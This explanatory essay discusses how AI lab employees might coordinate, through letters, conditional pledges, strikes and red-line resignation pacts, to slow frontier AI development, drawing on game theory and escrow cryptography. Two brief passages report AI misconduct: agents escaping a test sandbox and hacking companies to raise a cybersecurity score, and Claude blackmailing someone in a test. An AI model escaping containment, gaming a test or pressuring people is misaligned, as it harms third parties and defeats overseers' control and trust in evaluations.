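# Collective action by AI company employees as a way to slow dangerous AI development

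## What is being proposed, and why employees?

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the labs' employees, along with outside writers and campaigners, believe that AI development is moving faster than anyone's ability to make it safe. They propose that employees at rival labs act together to slow or stop it, by means ranging from public letters to mass resignation. The proposal focuses on employees because, besides computing power, building a frontier model requires researchers and engineers with rare skills, who can refuse to do the work.

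Technical work at a frontier lab falls into roughly two kinds. Capabilities work makes models more able. It includes pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, and much of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Safety work aims to keep models under control. It includes testing them for dangerous behaviour, monitoring what they do, and alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. The two overlap, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, but the distinction matters because several of the proposals ask employees to withhold only capabilities work.

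### Why worried staff keep building

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe that the labs can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders expect researchers to find a fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

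Two months earlier, Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. He nevertheless stayed at the company. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) interprets the two as agreeing about the danger but differing over whether the usual reason for carrying on is good enough.

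The usual reason for continuing is that a competitor will move faster if you stop. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon says that the fear at Anthropic of OpenAI and China "sometimes feels" excessive, and that it helps people justify pushing ahead. Money also keeps people in their jobs. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, so he forfeited all of them (he kept his equity in OpenAI). In an article carried by CuencaHighLife, Steven Adler, formerly on OpenAI's safety team, described people with qualms taking AI jobs because they expect few other chances to make money in the future.

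Many employees are not torn. Journalist Jasmine Sun found genuine optimism among the mixed motives of San Francisco's AI builders (*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, 2026). Others think the danger is real but their own project is harmless.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a pledge scheme proposed in May 2026, suggests that many worried researchers carry on because they feel powerless to change anything alone. This last explanation matters most for the proposals. By staying, these researchers may also mislead the public, who can reasonably infer that the risk is small if the people who know the technology best keep building it.

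### Stopping alone

The feeling of powerlessness has some basis. Economists use the term "collective action problem" for a situation in which everyone in a group would gain if they all acted, but each loses something by acting and has little effect on the outcome alone. This problem exists both among the researchers in a lab and among the labs.

A researcher who quits a large team loses salary, shares and the chance to be heard by management, while colleagues take over the project. Private persuasion may be no more effective. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher describes asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence against a military deal. Dean had publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but the researcher does not think Dean acted on the request.

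AI labs are usually compared to players in a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the comparison holds exactly, a promise to slow down would not be credible, since each lab would gain by breaking it. Lab leaders describe a less severe conflict. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that pacing development "is in everyone's interest". A lab that would hold back if it were confident its rivals would too is in what game theorists call an assurance game.

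How employees can help depends on whether the labs are in an assurance game or a true prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, employees need only make restraint believable, for instance by showing that people at every lab are ready to stop at the same time. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to change the payoffs, so that a company that races loses the people it needs to race. Altman's words do not settle which game the labs are in. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) points out that the two companies need nobody's permission to slow their own work, and they have gone on training stronger models.

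The two problems also interact. If the staff of one lab overcome theirs completely and halt its capabilities work, they hand the lead to a lab whose staff did not organise. A commenter raised this objection under *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good). Leaving can backfire more directly. In 2021 seven people left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting safety. They founded Anthropic, which added another competitor to the race.

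This is why proponents insist on acting across companies. The companies could in principle make such an agreement themselves, but Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust law may deter them from cooperating even where cooperation would clearly do good.

Some people think a lone exit can achieve something. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions closed because it judged its own product too dangerous, governments would have to take notice, whatever its rivals did next. Coxon's resignation is a small test of this idea. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *'Gambling with our lives'*, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so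 the episode is weak evidence that an exit changes minds in government.

### What staff could do

Calls for employee action can have three different aims: to get a government to step in, to get a company to drop a particular kind of work, or to stop development by having the people who do it withdraw their labour. Success at one is weak evidence about the chances of another. The options below are ordered roughly by how much the employee sacrifices, from least to most.

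Signing a joint letter requires the least sacrifice from employees. Such a letter is meant to inform, and often to prompt a government to act. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of rival labs signed "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the US government's help in building the tools for a slowdown, with no demand that any company slow down now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. Employees risk little by signing a letter their boss has signed, which helps attract signatures but gives little evidence of what they would give up.

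Staff can also address a letter to management to start negotiations. More than 600 Google employees signed one this spring asking the company not to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks, but Google made a deal to allow it anyway.

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if enough others promise the same. In the May 2026 scheme, signers would leave capabilities work for a set number of months once a set number of staff at every frontier lab had signed. Until then, the pledge serves to inform people more forcefully than a letter would, because signers declare that they are willing to make a sacrifice. Once enough staff have signed, it is meant to delay AI development and give governments time to act.

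Employees can also refuse particular work while keeping their jobs. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London want a formal right for any employee to decline, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project. They also want Google to restore an old commitment against building AI for weapons (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Refusing lets employees avoid taking part in work they consider wrong and gives the group something to bargain with. But even when a refusal works, the company can continue with everything else.

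The same campaign has raised the possibility of research strikes. Strikers would stay at their desks and keep making minor updates, but withhold work likely to substantially improve Gemini, Google's main AI product. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, relays a report that they would try to avoid detection. Secrecy protects the strikers but defeats part of the strike's purpose. A hidden strike can delay a product, but management will not make concessions over what looks like an ordinary bad quarter, and no government will notice it. Any pressure to negotiate may have to come from the public threat to strike.

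In a walkout, employees openly stop work. The largest precedent in the industry is the Google walkout of November 2018, when 20,000 employees and contractors left their desks for a day to protest sexual harassment and helped end forced arbitration for full-time staff. A one-day walkout shows how many people object and puts pressure on the company, but it delays little work. A walkout has to last weeks or months to cause much delay, and participants are more likely to lose their jobs the longer it lasts.

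Mass resignation would withdraw the most labour, but employees would also lose the most. They would give up their income and unvested shares, and the many foreign researchers in the United States on H-1B work visas would lose the right to stay unless they found a new sponsor within 60 days. Resigning together might cause real delay and would certainly draw attention. Staff could do this only once, because they would have no more labour to withhold after leaving.

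The purpose of an action can depend on how many people take part. In the comments on *Stop pushing the bus*, one person thought a strike would be useless unless every AI researcher joined, in which case it would buy time. Another replied that a partial strike would still help in policy arguments, because researchers would have done more than make "worried noises".

### How the idea developed

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) is the first systematic treatment and covers 2013 to 2019. Most of the activism it describes concerned what companies did with AI, especially autonomous weapons. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract.

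Belfield explained such successes mainly by bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm the other side if it fails to agree and to withstand the harm to oneself. AI staff had this power because employers could not easily replace them. Estimates of the worldwide talent pool ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. AI staff also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers generally. Belfield also cited Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and had said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

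Belfield was less sure that any of this would last. More graduates would enter the field, and they might not share the outlook of a small community whose members all attended the same conferences. Few tech workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left. Fighting one project at a time, which two Google employees called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", also took a lot of work.

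Proposals to slow the technology itself, rather than protest against particular uses of it, appeared on online forums, apparently around 2023. In *Unions for AI safety?*, an EA Forum writer argued that a union spanning several labs could demand a pause from all of them at once, and strike at all of them if they refused. Commenters wondered whether AI workers were any more cautious than their managers. Under the other EA Forum post on unions, a commenter proposed a looser body modelled on the atomic scientists' federation of the 1940s. It would organise around safety alone, across companies and borders, and would not need to win a majority vote in any workplace, but its members would give up the legal protection that a union brings. On LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, *Do you work at an AI lab?* simply asked employees to quit.

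By May 2026 the idea had moved beyond online forums. The CWU's members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition for what would be the first union at a frontier lab. Only existing union members took part, so the several accounts that describe DeepMind's British staff as voting to unionise overstate the result. Google declined voluntary recognition two weeks after the vote but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

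### The case for employee power

Two writers used the DeepMind vote to make a general argument. In *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*, Kate Andrias (2026), a professor of labour law at Columbia University, argues that the people who train the models see risks before regulators, legislators or the public can, and understand the systems better than the executives who deploy them. They are also expensive to hire and hard to replace, she says, so they can insist on being heard. Andrias points to Hollywood, where writers and actors went on strike rather than wait for Congress to deal with generative AI, and won rules on how studios could use scripts, voices and likenesses.

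Garrison Lovely, who has written a book on the AI industry, begins with promises that Google broke. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The board met once, in 2015. Google dropped its published commitment on harmful uses in early 2025, and the Pentagon deal followed a year later. Lovely concludes that nobody should rely on executives' consciences, and that staff have to make giving in to pressure worse for a company than resisting it. To the objection that another lab will take the contract, Lovely answers that that lab's staff have the same leverage, and that action by one group of staff encourages others.

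Events since then have given the argument some support. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that their pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards backing state bills on transparency and independent audits. How much they contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI attributes the change to what it sees in its own technology, and executives also had political reasons for it.

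Lovely adds that staff should use their power while they have it, because the labs are trying to automate AI research and, if they succeed, will be able to replace their scarcest workers with computer chips. However, the pledge schemes require more power than Lovely claims staff have. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employer signs a contract with the Pentagon, but does not expect them to turn the companies away from what those companies most want to build.

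## How would a conditional pledge work?

Employees who would be willing to act together may never find that out, because nobody wants to go first. A conditional pledge addresses only this problem, and gives employees no new power. Economists and philosophers worked out the basic idea for things like dikes and streetlights, which benefit everyone nearby whether or not they helped pay for them.

### Assurance contracts

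*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town on a flood plain. Only a dike at least six feet high will save the town, and each resident decides separately whether to help build it. In Tabarrok's figures, a resident who helps gains 900 if the others help too and loses 100 if they do not. A resident who stays home while the others build gains 950, because the dike protects everyone. Each resident does better by staying home, whatever the others do, so the town floods.

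Residents may stay home for two reasons. They may fear that too few others will turn up and their own effort will be wasted, which economists call the assurance problem. Or they may expect the dike to be built without them and want to free ride. The philosopher David Schmidtz argued, first in his 1988 doctoral thesis, *Public goods and the justification of political authority*, that suitable contracts could get people to contribute far more than standard theory predicted. His 1991 book *The Limits of Government* describes an assurance contract, which binds a signer only if the rest of the group agrees to contribute enough to make the project worth the signer's money. Klosko (1992), reviewing the book, called this a money-back guarantee.

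The table shows how two versions of the contract change one resident's payoffs in Tabarrok's town. If nobody helps, everyone gets 0 in every version.

| Arrangement | Helps, others do not | Stays home, others help | Helps, others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | −100 | 950 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people sign up | 0 | 950 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone signs up | 0 | 0 | 900 |

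Requiring enough signers removes the risk of wasted work, but free riding still pays 50 more than helping. Requiring everyone to sign also removes free riding, because a resident who doesn't sign gets no dike. The contract can still fail if signing takes even a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall. Residents who expect the others not to sign won't bother, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling.

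Another drawback of unanimity, Klosko objected, is that it gives anyone who refuses enormous leverage over the rest. Schmidtz accepted that some people are "honest holdouts", who sincerely do not want the good at the price, and a free rider can pretend to be one. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, another review of the book, argues that pretending is especially tempting if the organisers might later offer a contract that leaves out the holdouts.

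Many AI lab employees wouldn't sign a pledge because they sincerely believe that their work is safe or that its benefits outweigh the danger. A pledge for lab staff therefore has to take effect without everyone's signature, and some worried researchers may then hope that enough colleagues will sign without them. If the organisers miss their target and lower it, people learn to delay signing.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, neighbours contribute whatever they like towards a streetlight and get their money back if the total falls short. Excluding outcomes that would not survive small mistakes by the players, the neighbours end up with the streetlight whenever it is worth more to them than it costs. But the model assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else values the light, and Bagnoli and Lipman warn that people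 without this knowledge may contribute too little. Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, found support for the model's prediction in the laboratory, where participants also knew each other's incomes and valuations.

A researcher at Google DeepMind knows much less than this about colleagues, let alone about staff at a Chinese lab. Nobody knows how many researchers would have to stop work to slow AI development by a given amount, whereas Tabarrok's residents are certain that a six-foot dike will be enough.

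### How a trigger changes the outcome

When people cannot tell who would join them, tiny differences between groups can determine what happens. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before the benefits of joining exceed the drawbacks and that person joins. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

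If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break a window, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters first. Changing one person's threshold would reduce the number of rioters from 100 to one.

Granovetter intended the model to cover strikes too. Being one of a few strikers is risky, especially for workers who are easy to dismiss, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. AI researchers on work visas probably have high thresholds for the same reason. Granovetter also warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does. A lab where nobody has ever walked out could still employ many people who would leave if 49 colleagues left first.

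A pledge can get the second crowd to act. Suppose organisers ask everyone to promise to act if and only if at least 50 people sign. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or lower can safely sign, because the promise takes effect only if at least 49 others are also bound by it. The second crowd contains exactly 50 such people: one with threshold 0, two with threshold 2, and one at each number from 3 to 49. All 50 sign, then act together. The person with threshold 50 sees them acting and joins, and the chain continues until all 100 people are acting.

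More generally, a pledge with a trigger of T signers can succeed if at least T people have thresholds of T − 1 or lower. It can work even if nobody has a threshold of 0, meaning that nobody is willing to act first. But it does not lower anyone's threshold. If 60 of the 100 would never act, a trigger of 50 cannot be met, though a trigger of 30 might be.

The example also assumes that signers keep their word. A crowdfunding site takes backers' money automatically once a project reaches its target, but a researcher who has signed a pledge still has to stop working when it takes effect, and may again doubt that the others will. Suppose the signer with threshold 20 backs out. That leaves 49 people, so the signer with threshold 49 has only 48 others and drops out too. The signer with threshold 48 then has only 47 others, and the group shrinks one by one until 20 people remain.

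Tabarrok's model avoids this problem by assuming that the contract is enforceable, but a promise to stop work may not be. Without enforcement, organisers need many more willing people than the trigger requires, so that a few defections do not lead the others to back out too.

### The May 2026 pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes the most detailed pledge scheme for AI researchers, which would begin with a survey. The survey would ask lab employees whether they would publicly sign any version of a pledge to stop and what was holding them back, whereas earlier surveys asked researchers how dangerous they thought AI was. Because employees could lose their jobs for answering honestly, the author expects the survey to need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar institution as a partner.

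If the survey went well, organisers would set N, the number of signers needed at each lab, and K, the minimum number of months for which signers would then "walk away" from capabilities work. Walking away could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and refusing to do anything but safety research. The pledge is partly modelled on a recent moratorium in synthetic biology, in which researchers agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

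Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The website would keep the names confidential and publish them only if the trigger was met. Until then it would show a running total for each lab under a false label, such as 27 signers at "Org A" and 98 at "Org B". With so few labs, insiders could probably guess which label was theirs. Signers who saw the total rising would know that they might soon have to stop work. Management would see it too, and could use the time to offer key people more money or find replacements.

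The author's provisional list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signers at each is meant to reassure researchers who fear that stopping would help a rival. In 2023, a LessWrong commenter described how this fear might block any agreement. In this account, Anthropic's engineers think their company is more responsible than OpenAI and DeepMind, so they believe it would be irresponsible to quit and leave the field to those two. Engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind reason the same way about companies they trust less. The commenter supposed that Meta's engineers had chosen to work there because they were not worried about safety, so they would never sign.

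A pledge could take effect only once enough employees at every lab had signed. This would meet the condition set by the Anthropic engineers, who would stop only if everyone else did, but it would also let the least worried lab's staff block the pledge. If xAI were one signature short of its threshold, the pledge would have no effect, however many people had signed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The author recognises that Chinese researchers may be unable to sign, since doing so could bring government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job, and asks whether Western researchers would take part without them. Leaving out Alibaba and DeepSeek would make the trigger easier to reach but the promise less reassuring. The answer may depend on K. One respondent to the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's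 staff to cooperate. By the same reasoning, a pause of a month or two could leave out some of the labs further back without letting them take the lead.

Signers could also withdraw. They would be expected to do so if they left the lab, so that the count includes only current employees, and they might need to if their circumstances changed. But the right to withdraw weakens the pledge most as the total nears N. Signing carries little risk while the total is far below N, because the promise will probably never take effect. As the total rises, early signers become more likely to have to keep the promise and have more reason to reconsider. Organisers could close withdrawals once the total neared N, but this might deter cautious people from signing at all.

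The author thinks that even a pledge that never triggers could strengthen the case for regulation, by showing that researchers are too reluctant to act for anyone to trust the industry to regulate itself. This is optimistic, because a low total might instead mean that researchers are afraid of their employers, do not trust the website, have never heard of it, or are not very worried, as the companies would surely claim. Granovetter's two crowds show why an outsider could not tell which explanation was right. A high total at six labs and a low one at the seventh would be much better evidence, because it would reveal a large group of people who were willing to stop and were waiting only for the last lab.

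### Resigning over red lines

Another LessWrong proposal from 2026 considers researchers who joined a lab because of its safety promises. Such a researcher might tell a manager, "If this company starts racing, I'll quit." If the company races anyway, one resignation will not change its decision, and a researcher who stays will be less convincing the next time they threaten to quit. The author therefore suggests that employees agree in advance to resign together if the company crosses certain red lines, and that they make sure the company knows about the agreement.

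Everyone would sign the same text. If hundreds of people made slightly different promises, management could not tell how many employees it would lose by making a particular decision. A third party would keep the signers' names confidential but tell the employer how many there were, and might also rule on whether the company's actions had triggered the pledge.

The May pledge takes effect when enough people are willing to stop, whatever the companies have done. A red-line agreement takes effect when the company does something specific, so the company can avoid the resignations by not doing it. The agreement works best if nobody has to resign. Staff can also start one at a single lab. However, it does not slow work that stays within the red lines or restrain rivals whose staff have signed nothing.

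Choosing the lines is difficult. A breach has to be serious enough that management believes employees would give up their jobs and unvested equity over it, but early enough for resignations to make a difference. The author doubts that anyone would sacrifice millions of dollars because Anthropic's model Claude had more or less blackmailed somebody in a test.

The company also has an incentive to look for loopholes. If a red line forbids training any model above a certain size without an outside audit, the company could train a slightly smaller model or hire a lenient auditor. A vaguer line, such as "reckless training", is harder to evade, but signers would be arguing about whether the company had crossed it just when they most needed to act together. A trusted third party could settle the argument, although the author concedes that this may just pass the problem to someone else.

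The number of signers would be informative even if nobody ever crossed a line. A lab that takes safety seriously could point to a long list of signers as evidence that its staff do too. If a lab said it cared about safety but none of its employees had signed, outsiders would have reason to doubt the claim.

### Paying people to sign

An ordinary assurance contract can fail simply because everyone expects it to. Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays those who signed if too few others do. *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok's essay for Cato Unbound, gives an example. Ten people would each get $100 of benefit from something that costs $800. An organiser asks each of them for $80 and promises that if fewer than ten agree, everyone who did will get $5. Someone who expects the contract to fail gains $5 by signing, and someone who expects the other nine to sign gains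 $20, because the contract then delivers $100 of benefit for $80. Signing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy.

Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work in laboratory experiments. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas report that bonuses designed to encourage early contributions nearly doubled the success rate of experimental crowdfunding campaigns. *Alex Tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund* relays figures that Tabarrok later described as definitive, which show a smaller but still substantial effect. In those figures, 44% of campaigns succeeded without a bonus, compared with 61% and 67% under two kinds of bonus.

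The LessWrong commenter who described the mutual distrust between labs in 2023 also suggested a conditional pledge for the labs' engineers. If at least 90% of the engineers at each of several named labs signed by the end of 2024, they would all quit. Otherwise, each signer would get $500. The commenter noted that this could only help if most engineers already believed they would be better off with all the labs shut and were failing to coordinate, because without that belief there was no collective action problem to solve.

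Tabarrok makes this condition exact mathematically. Let V be the project's value to each person ($100 in the example) and S what each signer gives up if it goes ahead ($80). If V is at least as large as S, the contract can attract enough signers to succeed. If V is smaller than S, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside those in which people choose at random) are exactly one signer short. Those who have signed are happy because they collect the bonus when the contract fails. Nobody else wants to sign, because one more signature would make the contract succeed, and that person would give up more than they gained.

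Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers, most of whom would lose more by quitting than they think a shutdown is worth. The model predicts that 899 of them sign, the sponsor pays out $449,500, and everyone goes back to work. Offering $5,000 instead of $500 would not change this, because the sponsor pays only if the scheme fails, while the engineers' losses come from having to quit if it succeeds.

Real engineers could not coordinate on exactly 899 signatures, but the bonus would still attract people who sign only for the money. An engineer who does not care whether AI development stops, and who would lose $1 million in pay and shares by quitting, would gain from signing only if they put the chance of success below about 1 in 2,000. A long list of such people would show that many engineers expected the scheme to fail, but almost nothing about how many were willing to leave. A commenter on *The Economics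 of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* had a similar worry about bonus contracts in general, that people who do not care about the project may pledge just to get the bonus, and may even try to sabotage the contract if it looks likely to succeed.

Some researchers would gain on balance. Anyone who believes the race has a real chance of killing them might value a halt far more than a salary, so that V exceeds S, but the scheme needs 90% of engineers at every lab to feel that way. A 90% target also leaves room for free riders, because signing is a dominant strategy in Tabarrok's model only when the contract requires everyone to sign. An engineer who was sure that enough others would sign could do better by refusing, because they would get the halt and keep their job.

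Tabarrok's result is also weaker when people's valuations are private, as they would be at a lab. In one example, where valuations are spread evenly from zero upwards and the organiser sets the terms to maximise profit, the contract succeeds only half the time. *Scaling Laws for Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a LessWrong post from 2023, argues that such contracts cannot raise large sums mainly because it is hard to find many people who all value the good above some minimum.

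Reducing what people lose when a pledge succeeds would do more than rewarding them when it fails. Sponsors could replace lost salaries or line up other jobs in advance. Asking people to give up less also helps. Most people would lose less by taking a few months away from capabilities work, as the May scheme proposes, than by resigning for good, so more of them would be better off overall.

### Counting signers without exposing them

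Each of these schemes needs someone to check that signers work at the labs, without the labs finding out who they are. The May pledge has no solution to this, and its author doubts that there is any risk-free way to verify a work email address. The employer runs the mail system, so it may notice a confirmation message from a pledge website. A personal address is safer but doesn't show where someone works.

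Reporting sexual assault poses a similar problem, because the first person to accuse a powerful offender may face disbelief and retaliation alone. Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed in *Information Escrows* that victims deposit their accusations with a trusted intermediary, who would pass them on only after receiving a set number against the same person. They thought the method could also protect whistleblowers.

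Callisto, an American non-profit, designed a system of this kind, which keeps a report unreadable until a second user names the same offender (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018, *Callisto*). The user's own computer encrypts the report before sending it. A method called Shamir secret sharing controls the release of the key. The key is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each report that names the same offender supplies one point on that line. One point reveals nothing about the key, since lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but a second point fixes the line and therefore the key. A lawyer can then read both reports and contact the people who made them.

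The same method works for larger groups, using a more complicated curve that takes more points to determine. In a pledge, each signer at a lab could supply one point, and the names would become readable only once N people had signed. No organiser would hold a list that a hacker could steal or that a court could, at least in theory, demand. Callisto's staff never hold a key to users' reports, because a court could order them to use it. The lawyers do hold keys, but the designers rely on attorney-client privilege to protect what the lawyers read. A body that counted pledges but gave no legal advice might not have that protection.

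Encryption cannot establish who is signing. Callisto admits users by invitation and checks their email addresses, which is reasonable when the person they fear is an individual offender, but signers of a lab pledge would be hiding from the company that runs their email. *A cryptographic solution to securely aggregate allegations* describes a related scheme for legislatures that would keep votes and voters' names secret until a majority had voted yes. The paper notes that the cryptography is feasible for a fixed group of members, but the staff of a frontier lab change every week.

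If fake accounts pushed the total past N, the real signers would stop work with far less support than they had been promised. The website would also publish their names, so an employer that wanted to identify dissidents would have a motive to add fake signatures itself. A lawyer could prevent most impersonation by inspecting badges or payslips in person, but would then know who the signers were.

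Identity checks can't catch a real employee who signs in bad faith. *Cryptography for #MeToo* improves on Callisto with a protocol that makes false accusations traceable. A similar protocol might let organisers identify people who signed a pledge dishonestly, and the risk of exposure could deter a few people. But organisers might not identify the dishonest signers until the others had already walked out.

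Someone also has to declare that the trigger has been met. Ayres and Unkovic observe that real escrow arrangements try to leave the agent as little discretion as possible. A headcount suits this well, since software can release the names automatically when the total reaches N. Deciding whether a company has crossed a red line usually takes judgement, unless staff choose lines that anyone can check, such as the release of a model without a published safety report. But such lines may miss the most dangerous things a company does, which happen in private.

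Escrow also carries the risk that people who would have acted alone will wait instead. Some deposits are never released because their condition is never met. Ayres and Unkovic worry that people who would otherwise have complained openly might deposit a complaint and wait, so that fewer complaints reach the authorities. Similarly, a researcher who was close to resigning could sign the pledge, feel that this was a contribution, and keep building models while waiting for others to sign. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors go ahead alone at any time, and a pledge could state that signing is no reason to stay.

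### When companies make the promise

Companies can also make conditional commitments, usually based on what their models can do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) considers a model that could greatly increase the number of people able to use catastrophic weapons. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model reached that point would have to put specified safeguards in place, or delay the work if it could not. This commitment applies whatever other companies do, so it has no assurance problem. However, a company that keeps it is at a disadvantage against rivals that have promised nothing.

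Anthropic makes this argument against pausing alone. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company warns that letting the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Labs do sometimes pause anyway. Altman said this summer that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios. But OpenAI was responding to an emergency, and a lab planning a long pause would have more reason to consider what its rivals would do.

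The closest company equivalent of the employees' pledge is a promise to pause if every other frontier lab gives convincing assurance that it will pause too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a similar pause around tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They could agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. They could all hire the same auditor, and all pause if any one of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require the tests and the pause. In each case, work would resume only once the developers had met safety standards.

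An agreement between companies would be much simpler to run than a pledge among their staff. It would need perhaps seven signatures and would cover all of a company's researchers and computers at once. The parties would have to check whether a lab had stopped training, which is hard, but they would not have to verify the identities of thousands of employees or keep them secret. But competitors who agree to hold back may face antitrust problems, and a company that writes its own safety commitment can usually change it.

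Employees could discourage a company from rewriting its safety commitments by signing a red-line agreement to resign if it breaks or withdraws one it has already published. Staff would not have to draft the red line themselves, and management would find it awkward to object to the company's own wording.

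## What have employees of rival labs asked for together?

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement addressed to the US government. Unlike the pledges described above, it did not commit its signers to anything. They asked only for the means to slow the whole field later if necessary.

The signers were worried about automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. The leading companies think they may be close to it, and the signers saw a real risk that AI would then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the means for all of them to slow down together. The signers therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the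 technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signers did not say what the tools would be. The hardest part is probably checking that labs keep to a slowdown. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, would start with labs disclosing more about how they train their strongest models and use them internally, then move on to international agreements that outsiders can verify. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints Wolfe's remarks in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary published the day after the statement, and points to some early technical work. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, report that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its developer discloses enough about them. An inspector might then be able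 to rerun part of a computation to check whether the developer described it truthfully.

The timing helped because, according to Axios, OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

### Who signed

The number of signers passed 1,200 within a day and had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Most signers gave their names. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones in a copy of the list made on the first day. The organisers listed the anonymous signers only by employer.

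The organisers did not put their own names to the statement, and readers have to trust that they listed the anonymous signers' employers correctly. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon joked that they had signed with their real name, but the organisers thought the pseudonym was cooler. So the organisers knew who at least some of these signers were. They also had less to fear from false signatures than the organisers of a pledge would.

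On the first evening Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company had signed. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
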